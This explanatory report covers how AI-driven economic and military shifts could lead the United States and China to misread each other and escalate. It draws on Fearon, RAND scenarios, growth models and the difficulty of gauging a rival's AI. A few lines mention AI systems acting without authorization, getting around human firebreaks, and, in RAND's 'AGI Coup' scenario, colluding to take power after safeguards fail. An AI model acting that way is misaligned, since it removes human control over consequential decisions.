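# How AI-driven shifts in economic and military power could lead states to misread each other and escalate

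## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the relative wealth of states and what their armed forces can do. Scholars of international relations ask whether these changes could lead states into conflict. They focus mostly on the United States and China, which build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and could end up in a military or economic war that neither wanted.

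A technology that raises output gives states more to trade and more to lose, and wars destroy output. Anyone who thinks AI could lead to conflict therefore has to explain why governments would fight when some deal would leave both sides better off. The puzzle also exists without AI. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon took the central puzzle of the subject to be why wars happen even though they are costly. Sanctions and export bans raise the same puzzle, since the sender loses sales and the target loses supplies. Wealth alone gives governments no reason to accept these losses. But the gains from AI may arrive fast and unevenly, so that a government worries more about its share of power than about its income, and outsiders have trouble seeing how large a rival's gains are.

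### The basic terms

A power shift is a change over time in what one state could win from another by force or pressure. If AI let one navy track submarines that it used to lose once they dived, its government could press the submarines' owner harder in every dispute without firing a shot. Growth alone need not shift power, since two rivals that both double their output have roughly the same power over each other as before.

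Misperception is a wrong belief about a rival's strength, aims or likely response. The American government invaded Iraq in 2003 believing that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, but American inspectors later found none. Escalation is an increase in the severity or scope of a conflict, whether economic, covert or military. A government escalates if it answers a ban on chip sales by breaking into the seller's power grid, or by cutting off supplies of ten minerals where it used to cut off one.

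Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but a workable one is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single system could then both audit a company's accounts and plan an army's fuel deliveries. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, does not use a common definition. Its editors found that most definitions share three elements: human-level performance or better on tasks that matter, a general rather than narrow scope, and some autonomy. The contributors differ far more on dates. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off. Miles Brundage, who prefers not to rely on the term, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable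 computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. At the end of 2026, Brundage's date looks like a much better guess, which leaves governments less time than Kreps assumed to learn to interpret one another's actions.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A state that buys computers to find weaknesses in its own networks can use the same machines to attack its neighbour's, and the neighbour knows it. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, and that technology and geography influence both conditions. With AI, the second condition is hard to meet. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI often run on functionally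 identical systems, so an outsider who sees the hardware learns little about its purpose.

Jervis also listed conditions that make cooperation more likely, including little harm from being exploited and an expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. An example with invented numbers shows how these two conditions interact. Suppose each of two governments either holds back on military AI or races. Both value joint restraint most, at 4 points. Racing while the other holds back brings 3, a race on both sides brings each of them 2, and holding back alone brings 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* points from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Now suppose both governments come to believe that the loser of an AI race loses nearly everything,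 so that holding back alone brings −6. The threshold rises to eight-ninths. Each government needs much more trust in its rival before it will hold back, even though neither has become more aggressive or would gain by exploiting the other's restraint.

### Misreading a rival, and reading it correctly

People who write about AI and war often conflate two accounts of how conflict starts. In the first, a government misjudges its rival, for example by mistaking a commercial data centre for a weapons programme or a bluff for strength, and acts on the error. In the second, it judges its rival correctly and still sees a reason to act.

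In the classic study of misperception, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and tend to see a rival's conduct as more centrally planned than it is. A minister who expects hostility from Beijing or Washington will find evidence of it in a subsidy, a merger or a delayed permit.

Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* explains how governments can misjudge each other even when they reason carefully and without bias. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent both. A state that is behind in AI would like to look strong, while the leading state may prefer to look weak for a while to avoid alarming others. Each side knows the other has this incentive, so it discounts what it hears and can guess wrong about the other's capabilities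 or resolve.

In Fearon's other mechanism, a state sometimes cannot credibly commit to uphold a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when neither side has guessed wrong about the other. For example, a government that will pull far ahead in AI within two years might promise not to use its lead against a neighbour. Even if the promise is sincere, nothing will force the government to keep it once it is ahead. The neighbour, seeing this accurately, may decide to act while it still can. Using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive attack.

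The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspections, hotlines and published test results help governments that would otherwise misread each other. They do little for a government that fears a lead it can already see, and they may make things worse by confirming how large that lead will be. As a rough test, misreading is the problem if a government would stand down after seeing its rival's laboratories and plans.

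This bears on the main disagreement in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps argues that the danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have, and concludes that fast development that others can reasonably observe could be safer than slow development that they can't. Kreps draws on the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

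Another difficulty is that Kreps's remedy addresses misreading, and not all of the cases involve it. Soviet leaders put missiles in Cuba partly because they knew they were well behind in long-range missiles, and more transparency would not have removed that motive. Kreps may still be right that ambiguity is a larger danger with AI than a known gap in power, since so much of a state's progress sits in code and data that outsiders never see. But the argument depends on that premise, and the nuclear record does not establish it.

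The two accounts can also combine in real crises. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, whatever the technical facts. An AI-enabled strike that disarms a nuclear power may be impossible, but leaders who fear that a rival is close to this capability could still attack to prevent it. Their reasoning would follow Fearon's commitment problem, even though the power shift they feared existed only in their estimates. AI can easily produce this combination because the shifts in power it is expected to cause are large but hard to measure.

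The security dilemma can persist even when two governments each know that the other is peaceful today. Neither can know who will govern the other in ten years, and that uncertainty is enough to keep both arming.

### Six routes from AI to war

In July 2025 four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the summary that RAND gives of the article, the routes are these:

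1. AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
2. Leaders expect a rival to gain such an advantage and consider attacking to prevent it.
3. AI cuts the human and material cost of war, so that aggression looks cheaper.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders deflect the public's frustration onto a foreign enemy.
5. An AI system takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control, and starts or worsens a crisis.
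6. AI tools that advise leaders give them wrong or very hawkish advice, and they miscalculate.

Of these paths to conflict, only bad advice from AI tools is entirely a matter of misreading. An accident leads to war when the other side mistakes it for a deliberate act. Opportunism, prevention and aggression made easier by AI can all stem from accurate beliefs, though in each case a leader who overrates what AI can do will be more likely to act. When the cause is upheaval at home, the pressure comes from a government's own public, and the rival may have done nothing.

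The four researchers judge that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly. They expect the old restraints to hold: leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the remaining risk. These restraints do not cover all six routes equally, and nuclear deterrence works mostly against deliberate attack. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon supports the point about deterrence. He argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test so complex an operation and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys. Deterrence protects Taiwan, Japan and South Korea less, because they have no nuclear weapons of their own and depend on what an adversary believes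 about American resolve.

The verdict relies on human oversight to guard against accidents and bad advice, but other specialists are less certain about this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, lists risks of bringing AI into the nuclear domain that include machines miscalculating, machines getting around the human "firebreaks" that slow escalation, and AI speeding up warfare. It adds that the balance of risk may change as experience with the systems grows. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the calmer view stated in its title, at least for the near future. The same article notes that in 2026 the Bulletin moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever; after the Cuban missile crisis it stood at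 12 minutes. The clock is poor evidence about AI alone, because the Bulletin's experts also weigh climate change and the state of arms control when they set it.

The sharpest disagreement is about preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It concludes that both mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war. Its disagreement with the RAND researchers depends largely on how large and sudden a lead one expects. If superintelligence would let its owner impose its will on every rival, a state about to fall behind has little to lose by fighting, and history is a weak guide because no earlier shift was so complete. If nuclear forces would still protect a state that fell behind,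 waiting is nearly always better than attacking. The RAND conclusion is better supported for the kinds of advantage AI has given any state so far, but it assumes the future will resemble the past, so it becomes less reliable as the expected jump grows.

The RAND researchers' verdict also covers only major war. A government that thinks war unlikely may feel freer to use sanctions, export bans and sabotage, and AI could drive a long and damaging escalation of that kind without proving the verdict wrong.

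### The rivalry in December 2026

The United States and China are holding talks on AI even as Washington tightens chip controls and Beijing threatens to retaliate. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping opened a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) had listed how to keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack among the open questions. In mid-November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced new curbs on remote access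 to AI chips, as Stanciuc reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Two days later, while Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, another American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, who said the Chinese see such "noises as a natural part of the relationship". Consistent with this view, Beijing has so far held its retaliation in reserve and extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which makers of chips and weapons need, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts expected Trump and Xi to discuss an extension at the meeting of G20 leaders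 in Miami in December.

Several other states can ease or worsen this rivalry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory, which the government in Taipei rejects. The Netherlands has the only company that builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have the money and energy to host very large data centres, and both Washington and Beijing court them. Russia is well behind in AI but has the world's largest stock of nuclear warheads. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for what AsiaOne describes as the first summit of the three powers.

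## How AI shifts economic and military power between states

A lead in AI gives a state more power over its neighbours only when it changes something they care about. Usually AI first has to raise the country's output. The government then has to collect or direct part of the gain, and the armed forces have to turn money and technology into units that can fight. The process can stall at any point. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence policy think tank CNAS, argues that even the owner of AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning the capability into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

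### From AI to output

Most early measurements of AI's effect on productivity are of individual workers. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which AI tools raised productivity by 14%. It also cites the economist David Deming's estimate that AI assists with half an hour to three hours of work a week in many American jobs. Together these figures imply a small gain for a whole economy. If AI makes three hours of a 40-hour week 14% more productive, weekly output rises by about 1%.

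The effect grows when people use AI for more of the week, or when an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) does the whole task. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. These companies were giving more workers access and moving from pilot projects to company-wide use, and almost a quarter used agents at least moderately.

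Forecasters disagree about how much AI will add to economic growth. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the decade after widespread adoption, which would leave the economy about 16% larger than otherwise. It expects much smaller gains in China and the euro zone, and any boost may not arrive until the end of this decade or the early 2030s. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future in which AI only assists people with one in which it works autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would cost so much growth that the benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for it. A government that believes such estimates will expect a large economic loss from delaying autonomous AI.

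Limited physical supplies slow the AI race. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson lists nine constraints on it, including the number of advanced chip plants, the machines that print the chips, and electricity. He also includes skilled workers, since elite AI engineers number only in the hundreds and few electricians can build data centres. Investors may have to find up to $9 trillion in five years. Local resistance also blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

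### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, economy A is 1.5 times the size of economy B, but B is catching up because it grows 4% a year while A grows 2%. AI then adds three percentage points to the annual growth of one or both.

| Who gets the extra three points | A's growth | B's growth | Size of A relative to B after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 4% | 1.24 |
| A alone | 5% | 4% | 1.65 |
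| B alone | 2% | 7% | 0.93 |
| Both | 5% | 7% | 1.24 |

When B alone gains, it overtakes A in about eight and a half years instead of about 21. Even if B alone gained just 1.5 points, the top of Capital Economics' range for the United States, the ratio would fall to 1.07.

The arithmetic is the same whichever country invented the technology. If A's laboratories make every discovery but B's factories, hospitals and offices put them to better use, B gets the extra growth. A government that watches only its rival's laboratories can therefore misjudge how fast the rival's output will grow.

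### Who has the inputs, and who uses them

The United States has most of the compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the performance of the large AI computing clusters it could identify was in the United States and about 15% in China. The gap in private AI investment is wider. Stanford University's AI Index reported $109 billion in the United States in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These investment figures somewhat overstate the American lead because they exclude China's substantial state funding.

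The United States has most of the world's AI computers, but in late 2025 it was well behind several small states in the share of its people who used AI. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of that year, which put the country 24th in the world. The figure was about 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 16% in China. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because Microsoft works partly from data on its own products, which have less reach in China. The estimates also don't measure how much work people hand over to AI.

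The outlook for poorer countries depends on whether they can adopt AI at all. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. A more optimistic estimate, from the World Trade Organization's 2025 report on world trade, is that incomes in low-income countries could rise by about 15% by 2040 if those countries halved their gap in digital infrastructure and adopted AI more widely. Capital Economics expects the effect on most emerging markets to be negligible or negative over the next decade. These estimates can all be right, because the optimistic one assumes investment that many countries cannot currently pay for.

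### Invention against diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of rising powers on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. He argues that a state rises when a general-purpose technology spreads through its whole economy faster than through its rivals' economies, a process called diffusion. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in nearly every industry and make other inventions more valuable. The older view is that power goes to whoever dominates the leading industries of the day.

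*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book, covers the historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, which on the older view should have let Japan overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

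Japan is the most useful of these cases because the two theories predict different results. But Japan might have failed to catch up with the United States however well its firms had used computers, because its property and share prices collapsed after 1990 and its population was less than half of America's. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up but China is likely to.

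Ding judges the United States better placed on AI because it is more able to spread computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy. By contrast, the experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) considered China highly unlikely to produce a major AI advance of its own, but thought it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workflows and weapons. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If China cares more about useful applications than about AGI, it could be following Ding's advice more closely than the United States is. So even analysts who agree that diffusion is decisive can disagree about which country is ahead.

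Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory works best in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technology will be general-purpose, and the productivity gains can arrive decades after the invention, much later than any elected government plans for. Whether AI is general-purpose is now much less in doubt, since one model can already write software, draft contracts and help design drugs. The delay is harder to judge. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, whereas a company can rent an AI agent by the hour. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. If it does, past delays are a poor guide, and a shift in power that once took a generation could take a few years.

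Ding describes AI competition as a sprint to build very advanced AI, followed by a marathon in which countries put it to use. Jackson adds that countries also suffer damage from AI along the way, such as leaks, deleted company code and disrupted services. Only one in five of the companies in Deloitte's survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A country that builds advanced AI a year late but loses less to such failures could end up with more of the benefit. How much this matters depends on how bad the accidents are, which Jackson's scenarios assume rather than predict.

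### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the period when Europe's industrial economies pulled away from China and the rest of the world, and notes that many measures of AI double every few months. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether a leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for a country to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

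Economic output today depends on a workforce that grows slowly. According to the essay, once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simplest model, output at time *t* is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant, so the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output.

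Under this rule, a larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger. If A again starts at 1.5 and B at 1, with *k* set so that A initially grows 2% a year and B about 1.3%, A's output is 2 times B's after 25 years, 3.5 times after 40 and 6 times after 45. The formula makes A's output infinite in year 50, so it can only describe growth before land, energy or something else runs short. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

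Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States, with a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters; it would need more than half. Forethought thinks it could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's would take it from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

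No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate Dutch chip-printing machines from scratch. Forethought replies that a break in trade might cut output threefold on all sides, leaving the leader's share unchanged, and that a country whose economy doubles every year would soon make up the loss. This seems too optimistic, because the leader can recover quickly only if its economy keeps growing that fast, and that growth depends on the chips whose supply the break has interrupted.

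The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's research instead of repeating it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and anyone who buys access to a model can train another on its answers. AI companies also want foreign customers. German workers might follow instructions from American AI to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then start building more robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid American companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

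A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying another country's technology will become much harder once AIs run the laboratories, because there will be no human employees to bribe or recruit. In this view, a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade. But foreign buyers could still try to copy the country's robots by taking them apart, and refusing to sell robots abroad would mean giving up much of the income from them.

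Ding and Forethought conflict less than they seem to, because they are concerned with different kinds of diffusion. Ding's theory is about how fast a technology spreads within a country, while Forethought's argument depends on how fast it spreads to other countries. A state could spread AI quickly at home while trying to keep it from other states, and American controls on chip exports are already a partial attempt to do the latter. Ding's theory fits today's AI better, because people, buildings and machines still limit what a country can produce. It would apply much less if robots could build most of those buildings and machines.

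### From output to state revenue

A larger economy gives a government more to tax, but the gains may go to people or companies it cannot tax. In Forethought's German example, a single American AI company could charge German customers monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several American companies compete, their German customers keep most of the gain, and the German government can tax it. Strong competition among American AI companies could therefore help foreign governments more than the US government.

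AI companies spend heavily before they earn, and the American tax law of July 2025 lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they buy it. A data-centre boom can therefore raise measured output for some years while adding little to corporate tax receipts. Governments that depend on taxing wages could also lose revenue if AI moves income from workers to shareholders.

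How a government spends its revenue can matter more than all of this. Suppose A spends 3% of its output on its armed forces and B spends 2%. Even in the case where AI boosts only B's economy, which overtakes A's, A still outspends B by 39% after ten years. If B then raises its share to 4%, A's military budget falls to 70% of B's. That one political decision changes the balance more than a decade of AI-driven growth did. The Soviet Union kept up with American nuclear forces for decades by spending a much larger share of a smaller economy on its armed forces.

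### From ideas and budgets to forces in the field

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains why good ideas are slow to become military power. Suppose AGI finds a much better way to make swarms of drones fight together. Engineers still have to turn the idea into a design that factories can make, and somebody has to build or convert the factories. The armed forces then have to buy the drones, train units to use them, and settle thousands of smaller questions about maintenance, tactics and who commands what. At each stage, people want different things and hold information that others lack. Fearon regards the resulting conflicts as a hard limit on any attempt to coordinate large organisations, and a more intelligent machine does not remove them.

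New weapons can take the United States many years to field. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready in 2015. Cheap drones should be much quicker to field, but the Pentagon promised in August 2023 that its Replicator programme would field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. States field new weapons faster when they are at war. Ukraine has used drones to slow Russian advances, and Azerbaijan's early use of them helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh.

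In the invented example, B's economy overtook A's after eight and a half years. If B's forces trail its economy by ten years, B would be richer than A but militarily weaker from then until about year 18.

Software is the likely exception to these delays, because an AI that finds flaws in a rival's networks does not have to be manufactured. Fearon thinks that if only one side could disable its enemy's communications and targeting while protecting its own, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a while, but doubts whether this is realistic. If both sides had the ability, neither could trust its own systems in a complex operation, which might make attacking a little less tempting. Ding's theory also applies least to software of this kind. Ding (2023) told the US Senate that the argument about diffusion mainly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other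 ways AI affects national security. A state might need only one excellent laboratory and one competent cyber command to gain an advantage in cyber operations.

For heavier forces, Fearon expects the largest military gain to go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient. That would depend more on how well the country's government and society work than on the AI. Fearon also guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. A state could then gain a lot of military technology without becoming much better at taking territory, and it would gain even less against a nuclear-armed opponent.

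### Eight futures from RAND

Pavel and colleagues at RAND combine these possibilities into eight scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and sort the scenarios by how many actors develop it and who gains.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies in several countries | The United States and its allies | Allies adopt AGI fast and jointly deny chips to rivals |
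| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about level | China, which erases the American edge | AGI stays expensive, and neither side can block the other |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and private groups | Neither the United States nor its rivals | AGI becomes cheap, and chips and models spread freely |
| The Corked Bottle | Nobody openly, though both powers continue in secret | Nobody decisively | A serious accident leads to a treaty with patchy inspection |
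| The New '90s | American companies working closely with Washington | The United States | AI favours attackers, and others trail by more than a year |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China | AGI suits central control, and democracies handle the disruption badly |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AI systems themselves | Safeguards fail and the systems work together |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads until conflict stops development | Nobody | China fears permanent decline and takes radical action |

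The researchers reviewed existing work, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. They chose the scenarios for their impact, so the list doesn't show how likely each one is. Most interviewees were AI specialists, which the researchers say may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions.

The scenarios' assumptions are more useful than their stories. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains through wide commercial and social use of AGI, much as Ding's theory would predict. The New '90s is closer to Forethought's case of a leader that keeps its technology to itself. The democratic coalition succeeds only if being first matters, and Pavel and colleagues admit that a fast follower might get most of the benefits. The same chip controls could therefore produce a lasting American lead or only a short delay, depending on how much being first matters, which nobody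 yet knows.

The researchers' grid has no separate scenario in which the United States and China both pull away from everyone else. They folded this outcome into the scenarios where one of the two gains more, reasoning that such growth usually favours one side. It deserves more attention, since most of the compute is in these two countries and the poorest states stand to gain least. In the invented example, this is the case where A and B both get the three extra points of growth. Their positions relative to each other barely change, but a third country still growing at 2% a year would be about a quarter smaller relative to A after ten years.

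## Why governments struggle to measure a rival's AI strength

A government that wants to know whether a rival is gaining on it in AI has to estimate how much compute the rival has, how well its engineers use that compute, and how widely its companies and armed forces have adopted the resulting systems. Satellite images and customs records help it estimate compute, but it has to guess almost everything else from indirect signs, which go out of date within months.

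### What outsiders can and cannot see

Hardware is the easiest part of a rival's AI strength to observe. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and the data centres that house them are large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Outsiders can also read research papers, try out released models and look up their test scores.

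Even counts of AI hardware are incomplete. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation of public data, Epoch's 2025 figures for American and Chinese clusters cover only about 10–20% of the world's large AI clusters by performance. Clusters that a government wants to hide are more likely to be missing from the data.

Even an exact count of a rival's chips would miss much of its AI strength, as Miles Brundage points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A company can rent compute in another country, so a data centre's location does not show who controls the compute. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run war games. A laboratory with better training methods also gets more out of each chip.

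Unreleased models hide more of a rival's AI strength from Beijing than from Washington. Chinese companies publish the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of many of their best models, so American officials can download the models and test them on their own servers. The leading American companies keep their weights private and sometimes hold back whole models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, a model more capable than any the company had released, six weeks before it was announced. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, thinks the gap between Chinese and American models "may in fact be widening" because of such unreleased models.

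Governments find it hardest to observe how well a rival's military uses AI. A headquarters that plans its fuel deliveries with AI looks much like one that doesn't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides might then expect to win.

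Governments may not know their own AI strength well either, because private companies build the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) urges agencies to learn to check claims about AI without relying entirely on what companies tell them.

### How errors multiply

A rival's AI strength is roughly the number of chips it has times how much its engineers get out of each one, so errors in estimating the two can multiply. Suppose a government's analysts estimate that a rival has a million top AI chips, and trust this figure to within a factor of two. They also estimate how much the rival's engineers get out of each chip, and trust that to within a factor of three. The rival's actual strength could then be anywhere from a sixth of what they think it is to six times as much, a 36-fold range.

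The two errors will seldom both reach their limits in the same direction. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range at the same level of confidence is a factor of about 3.7 in either direction, because √((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.30 and *e*^1.30 ≈ 3.7.

Test scores of released models also help, because they reflect chips and efficiency together. If the analysts miss a shipment of smuggled chips, they will attribute the resulting model's performance to clever engineering. They will then underestimate the rival's chips and overestimate its efficiency, and the two errors will roughly cancel out. But this check works only for released models. If the analysts must also guess how much compute goes to secret military work, and that guess could be off by a factor of two, their worst-case error rises from a factor of six to a factor of twelve.

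Cautious planners prepare for the highest estimate of a rival's strength. If two equally strong rivals each allow for a sixfold error, each prepares for an opponent six times as strong as itself, and each then sees the other's preparations.

### Estimates of the American lead since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. By February R1 had briefly matched the best American system, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (reported in Business Today, 2026). The Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" and found that they had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American.

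The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the best Chinese model so far but still behind. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind, only weeks after Stanford's Index had put the American lead at 2.7%.

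Stanford and CAISI could both be right, because the percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 78% and 44%.

CAISI and Epoch account for task difficulty using item response theory, a method used to design school and university exams. In CAISI's version, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The analysts find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then determine when an American model first reached the same ability as a rival's model. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving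 a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The measured gap also depends on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the results DeepSeek published. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained for. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and a Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. CAISI did publish its scores and method, though, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results as a check.

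When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so about 20 times. K3 ranked first in building web pages, but a defence ministry would care more about these cyber results.

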